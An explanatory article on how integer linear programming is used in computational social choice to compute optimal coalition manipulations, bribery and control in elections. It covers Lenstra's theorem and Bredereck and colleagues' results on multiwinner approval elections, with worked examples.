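# Integer linear programming for computing optimal vote manipulations

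## Elections, manipulators and integer programs

Integer linear programming is a method for solving optimisation problems in which the unknowns are whole numbers and every condition is a linear equation or inequality. Researchers in computational social choice, which studies voting with the tools of computer science, use it to work out how a group of voters should fill in their ballots to get the result they want, or how few ballots an outsider would have to change to overturn a result. The method suits these problems because ballots are counted in whole numbers and many voting rules only add up points and compare totals.

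### Elections and ways to interfere with them

An election has a set of candidates, a list of ballots, and a rule that picks one or more winners. A ballot usually ranks all the candidates from best to worst, without ties. Under a *scoring rule*, each position on the ballot is worth a fixed number of points, and the candidate with the highest total wins. Plurality gives one point for first place and none for any other place. With m candidates, the Borda count gives m − 1 points for first place, m − 2 for second, and so on down to 0. Under k-approval, each voter gives one point to each of k candidates.

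In a Borda election with candidates a, b and p, three voters rank them a, b, p; one ranks them a, p, b; and two rank them b, p, a. The totals are a 8, b 7 and p 3, so a wins.

Suppose some people want p to win. In *manipulation*, voters who know or can estimate the other votes cast insincere ballots to get a result they prefer. The voters who coordinate to do this are the *manipulators*, or the *coalition*, and all other voters are honest voters. In *bribery*, an outsider with a limited budget chooses which voters to bribe and how they will vote. *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2006) began the study of how hard this is to compute. Its budget is either a number of voters or a sum of money, with a price for each voter. In *control*, an outsider, often the organiser, adds or deletes voters or candidates but leaves the ballots as they are.

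Manipulation and bribery both change ballots, but the coalition of manipulators is given in advance, whereas a briber must also choose which voters to approach. That choice can make the problem hard. Under approval voting, where each voter approves as many candidates as they like, Faliszewski and colleagues found manipulation easy to compute and proved bribery NP-complete. They count a tie for first place as a success for the favoured candidate, and remark that requiring sole victory usually changes the proofs very little.

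### Why manipulation is always possible, and sometimes hard

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that any voting rule that always selects a single winner, and under which at least three candidates can win, is either a dictatorship of one voter or open to manipulation. The two-voter case illustrates the argument. Once voter 1 has cast a ballot, the candidates that voter 2 can make win by varying their own ballot form a set called the menu. If manipulation never benefits a voter, voter 2's sincere ballot must always elect their favourite candidate on the menu. A case analysis then shows that the menu either always contains exactly one candidate, which makes voter 1 a dictator, or always contains every possible winner, which makes voter 2 a dictator.

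Every reasonable voting rule has some elections in which a voter can gain by casting an insincere ballot. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, proposed protecting elections by looking for a rule under which the winner is quick to compute but such a ballot is hard to find. They measured difficulty using the class NP, which contains the yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers can be checked in polynomial time given the right evidence. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. No NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm unless P equals NP.

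Many familiar voting rules are computationally easy to manipulate when there is only one manipulator. Bartholdi and colleagues gave a greedy algorithm that ranks the favoured candidate first, then fills each lower place with any candidate who can be put there without overtaking the favourite, and stops if there is none. They proved that it finds a successful ballot whenever one exists under plurality, the Borda count and several rules that use pairwise contests. With two manipulators, however, the problem is already NP-hard for Borda. The rule they found to be NP-hard even for one manipulator is a version of the tie-breaking system in chess tournaments, under which ranking a favourite first can also improve its rivals' scores. NP-hardness is a worst-case result, so it guarantees that some elections are hard to manipulate but doesn't show how common they are.

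### Integer programs and the linear relaxation

An integer linear program (ILP) is the problem of finding whole numbers x₁, …, xₙ that satisfy a list of linear constraints and maximise or minimise a linear expression. *Quantum Speedups for Integer Linear Programming* (Augustino and Chakrabarti, 2026) writes this in matrix form as maximising c·x subject to Ax ≤ b. *Integer Programming with Polyhedral Constraints on the Image* (Dhar, Randolph and Węgrzycki, 2026) instead starts from equations over non-negative variables and converts inequalities with slack variables, so that x + y ≤ 5 becomes x + y + s = 5 with s ≥ 0.

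The *linear relaxation* is the same program with fractional values allowed, and it can be solved in polynomial time. Every solution allowed in the original program is also allowed in the relaxation, so the relaxation's best value is at least as good as the best whole-number value and therefore bounds it.

A small program from MacIver's blog post *Rigging elections with integer linear programming* shows how an integer program and its relaxation can differ. It maximises v₁ + 2v₂ + 4v₃ subject to v₁ + 2v₂ + 3v₃ ≤ 5, with no variable negative. The relaxation sets v₃ to 5/3 and the other variables to 0, for a value of 6⅔. Rounding v₃ down to 1 gives only 4, and rounding it up to 2 breaks the constraint. The best whole-number answer is 6, for instance with v₁ = 2 and v₃ = 1. A solver would find this by splitting the problem on v₃. The branch v₃ ≥ 2 has no solutions, and the relaxation of the branch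 v₃ ≤ 1 has a value of exactly 6, so the solver can stop once it finds a whole-number solution with that value. Solvers handle much larger programs by splitting repeatedly and dropping any branch whose bound is no better than the best solution so far, a method known as branch and bound.

In the Borda election, a coalition joins the six honest voters to try to make p win. Every manipulator should rank p first, because moving p to the top of a ballot raises p's score and no other candidate's. This leaves two possible ballots, so let x manipulators vote p, a, b and y vote p, b, a.

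| Candidate | Honest points | Points from the coalition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 8 | x | 8 + x |
| b | 7 | y | 7 + y |
| p | 3 | 2x + 2y | 3 + 2x + 2y |

For p to do at least as well as a, 3 + 2x + 2y must be at least 8 + x, which simplifies to x + 2y ≥ 5. The comparison with b gives 2x + y ≥ 4. The program is therefore:

- minimise x + y
- subject to x + 2y ≥ 5 and 2x + y ≥ 4, with x and y non-negative whole numbers.

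Adding the two constraints gives 3x + 3y ≥ 9, so no coalition smaller than 3 can succeed. Taking x = 1 and y = 2 satisfies both constraints with equality, and all three candidates finish with 9 points. No other split of three manipulators works; for example, if all three vote p, b, a, then b gets 10 points and beats p.

Here the relaxation has a whole-number optimum, but it does not if p has to win outright. Linear programs cannot express "strictly greater", but scores are whole numbers, so it is enough to require a gap of at least 1, as MacIver does. The constraints become x + 2y ≥ 6 and 2x + y ≥ 5, and the relaxation has its optimum at x = 4/3, y = 7/3, a coalition of 3⅔ voters. A coalition must have a whole number of voters, so it needs at least four, and x = y = 2 shows that four are enough.

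With the same six ballots, a briber needs to change only two votes to bring p level with b for first place. Turning two of the a, b, p ballots into p, b, a leaves b and p on 7 points and a on 4. An organiser who can only delete voters has to remove four of the six, keeping one a, p, b ballot and one b, p, a ballot, which leaves all three candidates on 2 points.

### Counting voters by type

The Borda program has one variable for each kind of ballot, which counts the manipulators who cast it, rather than one for each manipulator. Most of the programs in this literature similarly group interchangeable voters into a *type* and use only the number of voters of each type.

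For a scoring rule with m candidates, the general integer program has one variable x_r for each ranking r, equal to the number of manipulators who vote r. These variables add up to the size of the coalition. For each rival c, one constraint requires p's honest total plus the sum over all r of (points r gives p) · x_r to be at least c's honest total plus the same sum for c. The program has m! variables and m constraints regardless of the size of the electorate, which affects only the constants.

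An integer program can represent the manipulators' votes with one variable per ranking, which counts how many manipulators cast it. With 4 candidates, this takes 24 variables. Using a separate yes-or-no variable for each pairing of a manipulator with a ranking would take 2,400 variables for 100 manipulators. It would also create many equivalent solutions, because swapping two manipulators' ballots doesn't change the result, and a solver could spend most of its time searching through them.

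MacIver used such a program with 24 variables to design a 100-voter election in which plurality, the Borda count, instant runoff and pairwise majority each choose a different winner. His program barely worked with five candidates (120 variables) and didn't really work with six (720 variables).

Grouping voters by type also shortens the input. Faliszewski and colleagues consider elections in which each distinct ballot is listed once with its multiplicity, so a million identical ballots take up one ranking and a 20-digit binary number. An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the length of that description cannot go through the voters one at a time, so it helps that an ILP over types does not need to.

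When there are many candidates and few manipulators, the integer program can group candidates instead. Two candidates are interchangeable if they have the same honest score and the manipulators value them equally, so a variable can count how many candidates of that kind receive a given number of the coalition's approvals.

### Few variables: Lenstra's theorem

Whether m! variables is acceptable depends on what one wants to prove. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* for a parameter k if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) times a polynomial in the input length, where f depends only on k but may grow arbitrarily fast. Such an algorithm can be much faster than an ordinary exponential one. With k = 10 and an input of size n = 1,000, 2^k · n is about a million steps, whereas n^k is 10^30.

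In 1983 Hendrik Lenstra proved that integer programming is fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter is the number of variables. Some such restriction is necessary because, according to *Space-Efficient Algorithm for Integer Programming with Few Constraints* (2024), the problem is NP-complete even with a single constraint if the number of variables is unlimited. Combined with counting by type, Lenstra's theorem implies that, for every scoring rule, coalition manipulation with unweighted votes is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of candidates.

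Trying every value can take far too long even when an integer program has few variables. Augustino and Chakrabarti point out that even with one variable, every solution can be exponentially large in the length of the input. Lenstra's method uses the geometry of the region instead. For example, the region where 0 ≤ x, y ≤ 1,000,000 and 1 ≤ 3x − 3y ≤ 2 is a long thin strip that contains no integer points. Branching on x means checking 1,000,001 slices. But the second constraint forces x − y to lie between 1/3 and 2/3, and x − y is an integer whenever x and y are, so considering the direction x − y is enough to show that there is no solution.

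In general, if a convex region in n dimensions contains no whole-number point, then it is thin in some direction with integer coefficients, meaning that the number of parallel whole-number hyperplanes crossing it is at most a limit that depends only on n. *Strongly log-concave measures and lattices* (Letwin, Reis and Rothvoss, 2026) gives the best known bound on this limit, of order n√(log n), and the limit cannot be much below 2n. Lenstra's algorithm finds either a whole-number point or a thin direction. If it finds a thin direction, it cuts the region along the hyperplanes that cross it and repeats the procedure on each slice. Every slice has one dimension fewer, so the recursion is at most n levels deep and the number of pieces depends only on n.

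Later work has mostly been about how the running time grows with n. Reis and Rothvoss (2023), in *The Subspace Flatness Conjecture and Faster Integer Programming*, trace the history from Lenstra's 2^O(n²) through Ravi Kannan's n^O(n) in 1987 to 2^O(n) · nⁿ, which Daniel Dadush reached in 2012. (All these bounds also carry a factor polynomial in the input length L.) Their own algorithm cut the time to (log 2n)^O(n). It is randomised, and it slices along several dimensions at once, as Kannan's did, but it finds much flatter subspaces to slice along. The best bound today comes from Augustino and Chakrabarti, who in November 2026 improved the search for flat subspaces and reached

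2^O(n) · (log 2n)^(2n) · poly(L)

on an ordinary computer, where the method of Reis and Rothvoss has 4n in place of 2n. They also give a quantum algorithm with exponent n.

Whether integer programs with n variables can be solved in 2^O(n) time remains open, according to *How to Round Spiky Balls into Submission* (2026). Older accounts, such as one from the University of Washington's Allen School of computer science (2024), describe this as the fastest time achievable under the Exponential Time Hypothesis. That hypothesis held that 3SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of logical clauses with three literals each, takes time exponential in the number of variables. Algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in the autumn of 2026, but most of the limit can be recovered from an older conjecture, made in 1990, which still stands. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues,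 2026) shows that this conjecture rules out 3SAT algorithms running in time 2^O(n^(1−ε)) for any constant ε > 0. The same limit applies to integer programming, because a 3SAT formula is already an integer program with the same variables. For example, the clause "X or not Y or Z" is the constraint x + (1 − y) + z ≥ 1 with each variable 0 or 1. The limit still leaves room for algorithms slightly faster than 2^O(n).

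These bounds do not predict running times in practice. Five candidates mean 120 variables, and no machine can perform 2 to the power of a multiple of 120 steps. Lenstra's theorem is used to classify problems, while people who compute manipulations use branch-and-bound solvers, which have no comparable guarantee but often finish quickly.

### Which way a reduction runs

A *reduction* from problem A to problem B is a fast procedure that turns each instance of A into an instance of B with the same yes-or-no answer. Anyone who can solve B can then solve A, so B is at least as hard as A. Writing manipulation as an ILP is a reduction from manipulation to integer programming, so manipulation is at most as hard as integer programming. This does not show that manipulation is NP-hard, even though integer programming is, because easy problems can be written as ILPs too.

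Plurality bribery can be solved with an integer program, though a simple loop also works. Let p be the briber's preferred candidate, s_c the number of voters who support candidate c, and z_c the number of those voters bribed to vote for p instead. The program minimises the sum of all the z_c, subject to s_c − z_c ≤ s_p + (the sum of all the z_c) for every rival c, with each z_c an integer between 0 and s_c. Faliszewski and colleagues solve the problem without an integer program. As long as p is not a winner, their algorithm picks any current winner and bribes one of that candidate's supporters to vote for p.

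The complexity results that follow from an ILP formulation depend on its size and structure. If its size is polynomial in the size of the election, the manipulation problem is in NP. If the number of variables depends only on the number of candidates, Lenstra's theorem applies. If the linear relaxation always has an integer optimum that can be found in polynomial time, the manipulation problem can be solved in polynomial time.

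Proving that manipulation is hard requires a reduction in the other direction, from a problem already known to be hard to manipulation. Bartholdi and colleagues did this for their chess rule. Under it, a candidate scores a point for each rival it beats in a pairwise majority contest, and ties go to the candidate whose defeated rivals have the highest combined score. Starting from a 3SAT formula, they create a candidate for each clause, a candidate for each literal (a variable or its negation), and a favourite c. Each clause candidate has beaten the three literals in its clause and lost to everyone else. They add extra candidates so that c and the clause candidates tie for the lead, with each clause candidate exactly three points behind c on the tie-break. Only the contests between a variable and its negation are still undecided. A clause candidate catches c only if all three of its literals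 win their last contest. If a losing literal is read as "true", c wins outright exactly when every clause contains a true literal.

The last step is to construct ballots that produce these contests. Bartholdi and colleagues show that n(n − 1) voters can produce any pattern of wins, losses and ties among n candidates, with a two-vote margin in every contest that isn't tied. A single manipulator's ballot can then break the ties between literals but can't change any other result, so finding a successful ballot amounts to solving the formula.

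## Dividing a coalition's approvals to change a shortlist

A university jury has to choose two pieces for a graduation ceremony from six: two by Beethoven (b₁ and b₂), two by Mozart (m₁ and m₂), one from a video game (o₁) and one from a film (o₂). Each of the seven jurors approves two pieces, and the two pieces with the most approvals win. The three junior jurors approve o₁ and o₂. Two of the four seniors prefer Beethoven and the other two prefer Mozart. If everyone votes sincerely, each classical piece gets two approvals, and o₁ and o₂ win with three each.

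The seniors can change this by dividing their eight approvals differently. Two classical pieces need four approvals each to beat o₁ and o₂ outright, so all eight must go to the same two pieces. If all four seniors approve b₁ and m₁, those two win.

The example comes from *On Coalitional Manipulation for Multiwinner Elections* (Bredereck, Kaczmarczyk and Niedermeier, 2019), which extends their 2017 conference paper of the same title. They were the first to study how a coalition can manipulate an election with several winners.

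### The model

The voting rule is l-Bloc, in which each voter approves exactly l candidates and the k candidates with the most approvals form the shortlist. The jury uses l = k = 2. When l = 1, the rule is called the single non-transferable vote. Poland elected its Board of Research Excellence with a variant of l-Bloc.

There are m candidates and n honest voters, and the r manipulators know all the honest ballots. If the election had only one winner, the coalition could check for each candidate whether it could make that candidate win. There are too many shortlists to check this way, since 10 candidates can be chosen from 50 in more than 10 billion ways. Aiming to elect one particular candidate is a poor substitute, because the coalition usually cares about the other seats too. The four seniors, for example, could elect any of the six pairs of classical pieces in the same way as b₁ and m₁.

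The model therefore needs a measure of how good each shortlist is. *Complexity of Strategic Behavior in Multi-Winner Elections* (Meir, Procaccia and colleagues, 2008) had already studied a single manipulator who gives each candidate a utility and values a shortlist at the sum of its members' utilities. Bredereck and colleagues let every manipulator give each candidate a non-negative integer utility, and ask whether the coalition can fill in its r ballots so that the winning shortlist is worth at least a threshold q.

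### Three ways to value a shortlist

When the manipulators disagree, there is more than one way to combine their utilities. Bredereck and colleagues define three:

- The *utilitarian* value of a shortlist is the sum of all the manipulators' utilities for all its members.
- The *egalitarian* value is the total utility of the worst-off manipulator.
- The *candidate-wise egalitarian* value takes the lowest utility that any manipulator gives each member, and adds these up.

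Suppose there are two manipulators with these utilities:

| | b₁ | b₂ | m₁ | m₂ | o₁ | o₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulator 1 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Manipulator 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Each valuation then has a different favourite among the shortlists of two:

| Shortlist | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Candidate-wise egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| b₁, m₁ | **20** | 6 | 5 |
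| b₁, m₂ | 18 | **8** | 1 |
| b₂, m₁ | 16 | 7 | **6** |

The candidate-wise value is never higher than the egalitarian one, because the lowest utility for each candidate can come from a different manipulator. Bredereck and colleagues suggest using the candidate-wise value when the candidates are investments and the manipulators are financial experts who disagree about the returns. The value is then the sum of the most pessimistic forecasts for each investment.

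Maximizing the utilitarian value, which is the coalition's total utility, can leave a manipulator worse off than sincere voting would. Suppose there are two seats, each voter approves one piece, and three honest voters have given two approvals to o₁ and one to m₂. If the two manipulators vote sincerely, for b₁ and m₂, then o₁ and m₂ win, giving manipulator 1 a utility of 0 and manipulator 2 a utility of 7. If both approve b₁, then o₁ and b₁ win, and the total rises from 7 to 11, but manipulator 2's share falls from 7 to 1. Maximizing the total makes sense if manipulator 1 can compensate manipulator 2, for example with money. The model assumes that manipulator 2 stays in the coalition either way.

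### One value per candidate

Under the utilitarian and candidate-wise valuations, each candidate adds a fixed amount to the value of a shortlist, whoever else is on it. The coalition can therefore replace its r lists of utilities with a single list that gives each candidate the sum of its utilities (utilitarian) or their minimum (candidate-wise). In the example, the utilitarian values are 11 for b₁, 7 for b₂, 9 for m₁ and 7 for m₂. The egalitarian valuation has no such list, so finding its best shortlist is NP-hard, and the next section uses an integer program to do it.

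The single list also settles how to treat ties. When several candidates tie at the cut-off and there are too few seats for all of them, the coalition's best choice depends on how it expects the tie to break. A *fixed-order* rule gives the seats to whichever tied candidates come first in an order that everyone knows in advance. *Optimistic* manipulators assume that the tie will break in the way that is best for the coalition, and *pessimistic* ones assume the worst. If one of the four seniors missed the vote, for example, the other three could get b₁ and m₁ level with o₁ and o₂ on three approvals each. Optimists would count that as a success, but pessimists would have to assume that o₁ and o₂ win. Voting differently wouldn't help the pessimists, because three voters can't give any piece more than three approvals.

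When each candidate has a single value, optimists can break ties by a fixed order from most to least valuable, and pessimists by the reverse order. These orders work in every election and for any number of seats, so an algorithm for fixed-order ties also handles optimistic and pessimistic ones. No fixed order works for every number of seats under the egalitarian valuation. If the four classical pieces in the example tie for one seat, the best choice is m₁, but if they tie for two seats, it is b₁ and m₂.

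### Counting approvals instead of ballots

A coalition of r manipulators, each approving l candidates, only has to decide how many approvals to give each candidate in total. These numbers must add up to r·l, and none can be larger than r, because each manipulator can approve a candidate only once. Any numbers that meet these two conditions can be turned into valid ballots by listing the approvals candidate by candidate and dealing them out to the manipulators in turn. Every manipulator gets exactly l approvals. Nobody gets two for the same candidate, because a candidate's approvals are next to each other in the list and there are at most r of them.

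This makes the problem easy when there is only one seat. Lin (2010), in *The Complexity of Manipulating k-Approval Elections*, lists manipulation as solvable in polynomial time for every k and shows that bribery is NP-complete for k ≥ 3. Bredereck and colleagues credit him with a linear-time greedy algorithm for manipulation. A greedy method can start by having every manipulator approve the favourite, p, which fixes p's final score. Their other approvals must go to p's rivals, and each rival can take up to r of them, as long as it doesn't overtake p. The manipulation succeeds exactly when no rival is already ahead of p's final score and the rivals together have enough room for all the remaining approvals.

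Lin gives an example in which only one division of a coalition's votes makes its favorite the sole winner. There are three candidates, x, y and z, and each voter vetoes one of them, which is the same as approving the other two. The candidate with the fewest vetoes wins. Among 100 honest voters, 40 veto x, 35 veto y and 25 veto z. A coalition of 22 voters likes x best and z least. If they all veto z, y wins. If six of them veto y and the other 16 veto z, x wins with 40 vetoes to 41 each for y and z.

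The honest voters give x 60 approvals, y 65 and z 75. The coalition's 22 manipulators all approve x, raising it to 82, and have 22 more approvals to give out. x is the sole winner only if y gets at most 16 of these and z at most 6, so the coalition must give exactly 16 to y and 6 to z. If all 22 manipulators cast the same ballot, x loses.

### Finding the best shortlist

With several seats, the coalition also has to choose which candidates to help. Bredereck and colleagues solve this by trying every possible combination of z, the lowest score on the shortlist, and w, the winner with that score who comes last in the tie-breaking order. A candidate ahead of w in the order then needs at least z approvals to win a seat, and a candidate behind w needs at least z + 1.

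For each pair of z and w, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Find the candidates who are past the cut-off on honest votes alone. They are certain to win. If there are k or more of them, there is no seat for w, so discard the pair.
2. Give w the approvals it needs to finish on exactly z. If it already has more than z, or needs more than r, discard the pair.
3. For every other candidate c, work out d_c, the number of approvals it lacks to reach the cut-off. If d_c is at most r, the coalition can get c elected.
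4. Fill the remaining seats with the most valuable set of such candidates that the coalition can afford with its remaining approvals.

Step 4 is a *knapsack problem*, in which one has to pick items with the highest total value without exceeding a weight limit. Let v_c be the value of candidate c, k′ the number of seats still to fill and s′ the number of approvals left after helping w. Let y_c be 1 if c gets a seat and 0 otherwise. The problem is then to

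- maximise the sum of v_c · y_c
- subject to: the y_c add up to k′, and the sum of d_c · y_c is at most s′.

This is a small integer program, but it has a fast solution of its own. Consider an election with three seats in which each voter approves one candidate, there are 30 honest voters and four manipulators, and ties go to the candidate who comes first in the alphabet:

| Candidate | Honest approvals | Value to the coalition |
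|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 3 |
| D | 5 | 4 |
| E | 4 | 6 |

A is sure of a seat. To get past B, candidates C and D each need two more approvals and E needs three. The coalition has only four approvals, so it cannot elect both D and E, the two most valuable candidates. If it elects E, it has one approval left, so B keeps the third seat and the shortlist is worth 6. If it instead gives two approvals each to C and D, both are elected and the shortlist is worth 7. The algorithm finds this solution when z = 7 and w = D, giving two approvals to D and the other two to C. The coalition has to split its votes to do this, because if all four manipulators voted alike, they could get only one candidate past B.

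Knapsack problems are NP-hard only when the weights can be very large. Here, no candidate needs more than r approvals, so the total is at most kr. The algorithm can therefore fill in a table of best(j, a), the highest value it can get by using a approvals to elect j candidates. For each candidate c in turn, it updates every entry to the larger of best(j, a) and best(j − 1, a − d_c) + v_c. The table has about k · kr entries and there are at most m candidates, so this takes O(k²mr) time.

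Bredereck and colleagues give the algorithm's running time as O(k²m²(n + r)), but their proof implies an extra factor of r. There are up to m(n + r) pairs of z and w, and solving a knapsack problem for each pair takes O(k²mr) time, so the total is O(k²m²r(n + r)), which is still polynomial. In practice the work is much less, because the coalition can raise w's score by at most r, so only r + 1 values of z are possible for each w.

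### Surplus approvals

Having too many approvals can also be a problem. Each ballot must contain exactly l approvals, so the coalition has to use all r·l of them, even if it needs fewer to elect the candidates it wants. It can safely give up to r approvals to each winner (except w, whose score is fixed) and to each candidate too far behind to reach the cut-off. But it can give at most d_c − 1 to a candidate c whom it could elect but doesn't want, because one more would put c past the cut-off and w would lose its seat.

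If s′ is at most r·k′, the newly elected candidates can receive all the surplus approvals. If s′ is larger, the coalition has enough approvals to elect any k′ of the candidates it can help, so Bredereck and colleagues elect the k′ most valuable ones and then check whether the remaining approvals can be placed.

This can miss the best shortlist, because the choice of winners affects how much room there is for the manipulators' approvals. Suppose there are two seats and four candidates, a, b, c and d, with ties broken alphabetically. Each voter approves three candidates and leaves one out. Of five honest voters, two leave out a, two leave out d and one leaves out c. Three manipulators value d at 10, a at 5, b at 1 and c at 0. They do best if one of them leaves out a and the other two leave out c, so that b and d win for a total value of 11.

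The algorithm considers this result when z = 6 and w = d. Helping d takes three of the nine approvals, leaving six approvals and one seat to fill. The most valuable candidate for that seat is a, who can take three of the six. The other three would have to go to b and c, but b can't take any without being elected and c can take only one, so a shortlist of a and d is impossible. If b is elected instead, a can take two approvals and c can take one, which uses up the remaining approvals. A method that considers only a for the last seat therefore never finds the best result.

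The knapsack problem can take care of this with a lower weight limit. Let h be the number of candidates, other than w, who are either certain to win or too far behind to be elected. The surplus fits if s′ is at most r·h + r·k′ plus the sum of d_c − 1 over the candidates whom the coalition could elect but doesn't. Rearranging this gives a limit on the total cost of the candidates it does elect:

r·h + (r + 1)·k′ + (the sum of d_c − 1 over all candidates the coalition could elect) − s′

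The algorithm only needs to use this number as the weight limit when it is smaller than s′. In the example, the number is 0 + 4 + 3 − 6 = 1, so b is the only candidate the coalition can choose. The running time stays the same.

### When there are as many approvals as seats

When l = k, as in the jury example, the manipulators never need to split their votes. Suppose some set of ballots elects a shortlist S, and one manipulator doesn't approve a member c of S. At most k − 1 of that manipulator's k approvals go to S, so at least one goes to a candidate outside it. Moving that approval to c raises a winner's score and lowers a loser's, so S still wins. This can be repeated until every manipulator approves exactly the members of S, with no approvals left over.

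The coalition can therefore look for a single ballot for everyone to cast. Bredereck and colleagues sort the candidates by honest score, with ties in the tie-breaking order, and try each candidate as the highest-placed one to miss out on a seat. All t candidates above that one win. The other k − t winners must come from the candidates below it who could pass it with r more approvals, and the algorithm picks the most valuable of these. In the jury example, if o₁ is the highest-placed piece to miss out, the four seniors can lift any other piece past it, so they can choose the two they value most.

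There are at most k + 1 possible values of t, and each takes O(m) time once the candidates are sorted. The total time, including sorting the candidates and adding up scores and utilities, is O(m(m + r + n)). With 50 candidates, 5 seats, 10 manipulators and 1,000 honest voters, m(m + r + n) is 53,000, while k²m²r(n + r) is about 630 million.

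## Choosing a shortlist that is fair to every manipulator

When the manipulators cannot pay each other, a coalition may prefer the egalitarian valuation and look for the shortlist that gives its worst-off manipulator the highest utility.

Suppose each voter approves two candidates, there are two seats, and 11 honest voters have already voted. Two manipulators have yet to vote. Manipulator 1 likes C and E, and manipulator 2 likes D and E.

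| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest approvals | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Utility to manipulator 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility to manipulator 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If both manipulators vote sincerely, A wins one seat with 6 approvals, and C, D and E tie for the other with 5 each. If the tie goes to E, each manipulator gets 1. If it goes to C, manipulator 2 gets nothing, and if it goes to D, manipulator 1 gets nothing, so pessimists would value this result at 0.

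They do better if both approve E and A. E then finishes on 5 while C and D stay on 4, so E wins the second seat and each manipulator gets 1. Every ballot must contain two approvals, so the spare ones go to A, who wins anyway. Giving a spare one to C or D would bring back the tie.

With six candidates, it is easy to find these ballots by hand. For larger elections, no polynomial-time method exists unless P equals NP.

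### Why the problem is NP-hard

The difficulty already appears when all the candidates tie and the manipulators are optimists, who can count on getting whichever k candidates suit the coalition best. Bredereck and colleagues prove that choosing those k candidates is NP-hard, by a reduction from *Set Cover*, the problem of deciding whether some h sets from a given list together contain every element.

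The reduction creates a candidate for each set and a manipulator for each element. A manipulator gives a candidate utility 1 if the set contains the element and 0 otherwise. There are h seats, and the coalition wants a shortlist worth at least 1. Such a shortlist gives every manipulator at least one candidate they like, so the h chosen sets together contain every element. Conversely, any h sets that do so give a shortlist worth at least 1.

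For example, take six elements and the sets P = {1, 2, 3, 4}, Q = {1, 3, 5} and R = {2, 4, 6}, with two seats. P appeals to four manipulators, and Q and R to three each. A coalition that maximised its total utility would elect P with either Q or R, for a total of 7, and leave one manipulator with nothing. Electing Q and R gives a total of only 6, but every manipulator gets 1, so a method that starts with the most popular candidate fails to find the fairest shortlist.

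This reduction relies on a tie that optimists can settle as they like. Bredereck and colleagues remove the tie, which extends the result to manipulation under every tie-breaking rule. With r manipulators, they add honest voters until each of the tied candidates has r + 2 approvals. They also add dummy candidates with at most one approval each. The coalition can give one approval to each of the k candidates it wants, which raises them to r + 3, ahead of the rest. It gives its spare approvals to dummies, who can reach at most r + 1. If the coalition is too small to have k approvals, the reduction adds manipulators who are satisfied with any shortlist. The coalition can elect any k of the formerly tied candidates without a tie and cannot elect anyone else, so finding its best ballots is as hard as Set Cover.

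The result for pessimists is perhaps surprising, because it is easy to work out how badly a given tie could end. The worst outcome is the lowest total any manipulator gets when the open seats go to the tied candidates that manipulator likes least, and computing it takes O(r · m log m) time. Choosing the ballots is the hard part. Bredereck and colleagues consider this case especially relevant because a pessimistic coalition wants a safe way to vote.

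### Few seats and few manipulators

A coalition could try every shortlist. With 50 candidates, there are 1,225 shortlists of two and about 2.1 million of five. The exponent in the running time grows with the number of seats k, so this is not a fixed-parameter algorithm.

Such an algorithm probably doesn't exist. The reduction turns a search for h sets into a search for h candidates, so the problem is W[2]-hard with k as the parameter, meaning it is at least as hard as Set Cover with the number of chosen sets as the parameter. This holds even when all utilities are 0 or 1 and the coalition only needs a shortlist worth 1.

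The problem remains hard even when there are also few manipulators. With r + k as the parameter, it is W[1]-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as finding h vertices in a graph that are all joined to each other, with h as the parameter. Researchers widely believe that no W[1]-hard or W[2]-hard problem is fixed-parameter tractable.

Bredereck and colleagues' W[1]-hardness proof starts from a graph with h colours and y vertices of each colour. The task is to choose one vertex of each colour so that every two chosen vertices are joined by an edge. The election has a candidate for each vertex, one for each edge between different colours, and another, c*, who is certain to win. There are h + h(h − 1)/2 + 1 seats, and every manipulator must get a total of at least y + 1.

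- For each colour, one manipulator gives c* utility y and each vertex of that colour utility 1. This manipulator reaches y + 1 only if the shortlist contains a vertex of that colour.
- For each pair of colours, one manipulator gives c* utility y and each edge between those colours utility 1, so the shortlist must contain such an edge. Together with c*, these requirements use up all the seats, so there is exactly one vertex per colour and one edge per pair.
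- For each colour and each other colour, two more manipulators check that the chosen edge ends at the chosen vertex. Number the vertices of each colour from 1 to y. For red and blue, one manipulator gives red vertex a utility a, and gives each red–blue edge that ends at red vertex a utility y + 1 − a. The other manipulator has these two utilities the other way round.

If the shortlist contains red vertex a and an edge ending at red vertex a′, the two checking manipulators get y + 1 + (a − a′) and y + 1 − (a − a′). Both reach y + 1 only if a = a′. With three colours, the election has 7 seats and 18 manipulators, however large the graph is.

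The manipulators in this proof use y + 1 different utilities, from 0 to y, so the number of utilities grows with the graph. The Set Cover reduction uses only the utilities 0 and 1, but has one manipulator per element. Neither proof covers a small coalition whose members use only a few different utilities, and an integer program can solve the problem in that case.

### Candidates of the same type

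The program groups candidates by *type*, the list of utilities that the manipulators give a candidate, one from each manipulator. With r manipulators and u different utilities, there are at most u^r types. For example, five manipulators who rate candidates 0, 1 or 2 can produce up to 3⁵ = 243 types. In the six-candidate example, A, B and F have type (0, 0), C has type (1, 0), D has type (0, 1) and E has type (1, 1).

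The value of u is plausibly small. Kaczmarczyk (2021), in *Algorithmic Aspects of Resource Allocation and Multiwinner Voting*, points out that people tend to simplify when they evaluate things and may only sort them into desirable and undesirable. He uses this to write integer programs for dividing goods fairly among a few people, and his experiments suggest that the approach works in practice.

The simplest program is for optimists when all the candidates tie. Let N(t) be the number of candidates of type t, v_i(t) the utility manipulator i gives each of them, and x(t) the number of them who win seats. The program is to

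- maximise s
- subject to: x(t) ≤ N(t) for every type t; the x(t) add up to k; and, for every manipulator i, the sum of v_i(t) · x(t) is at least s.

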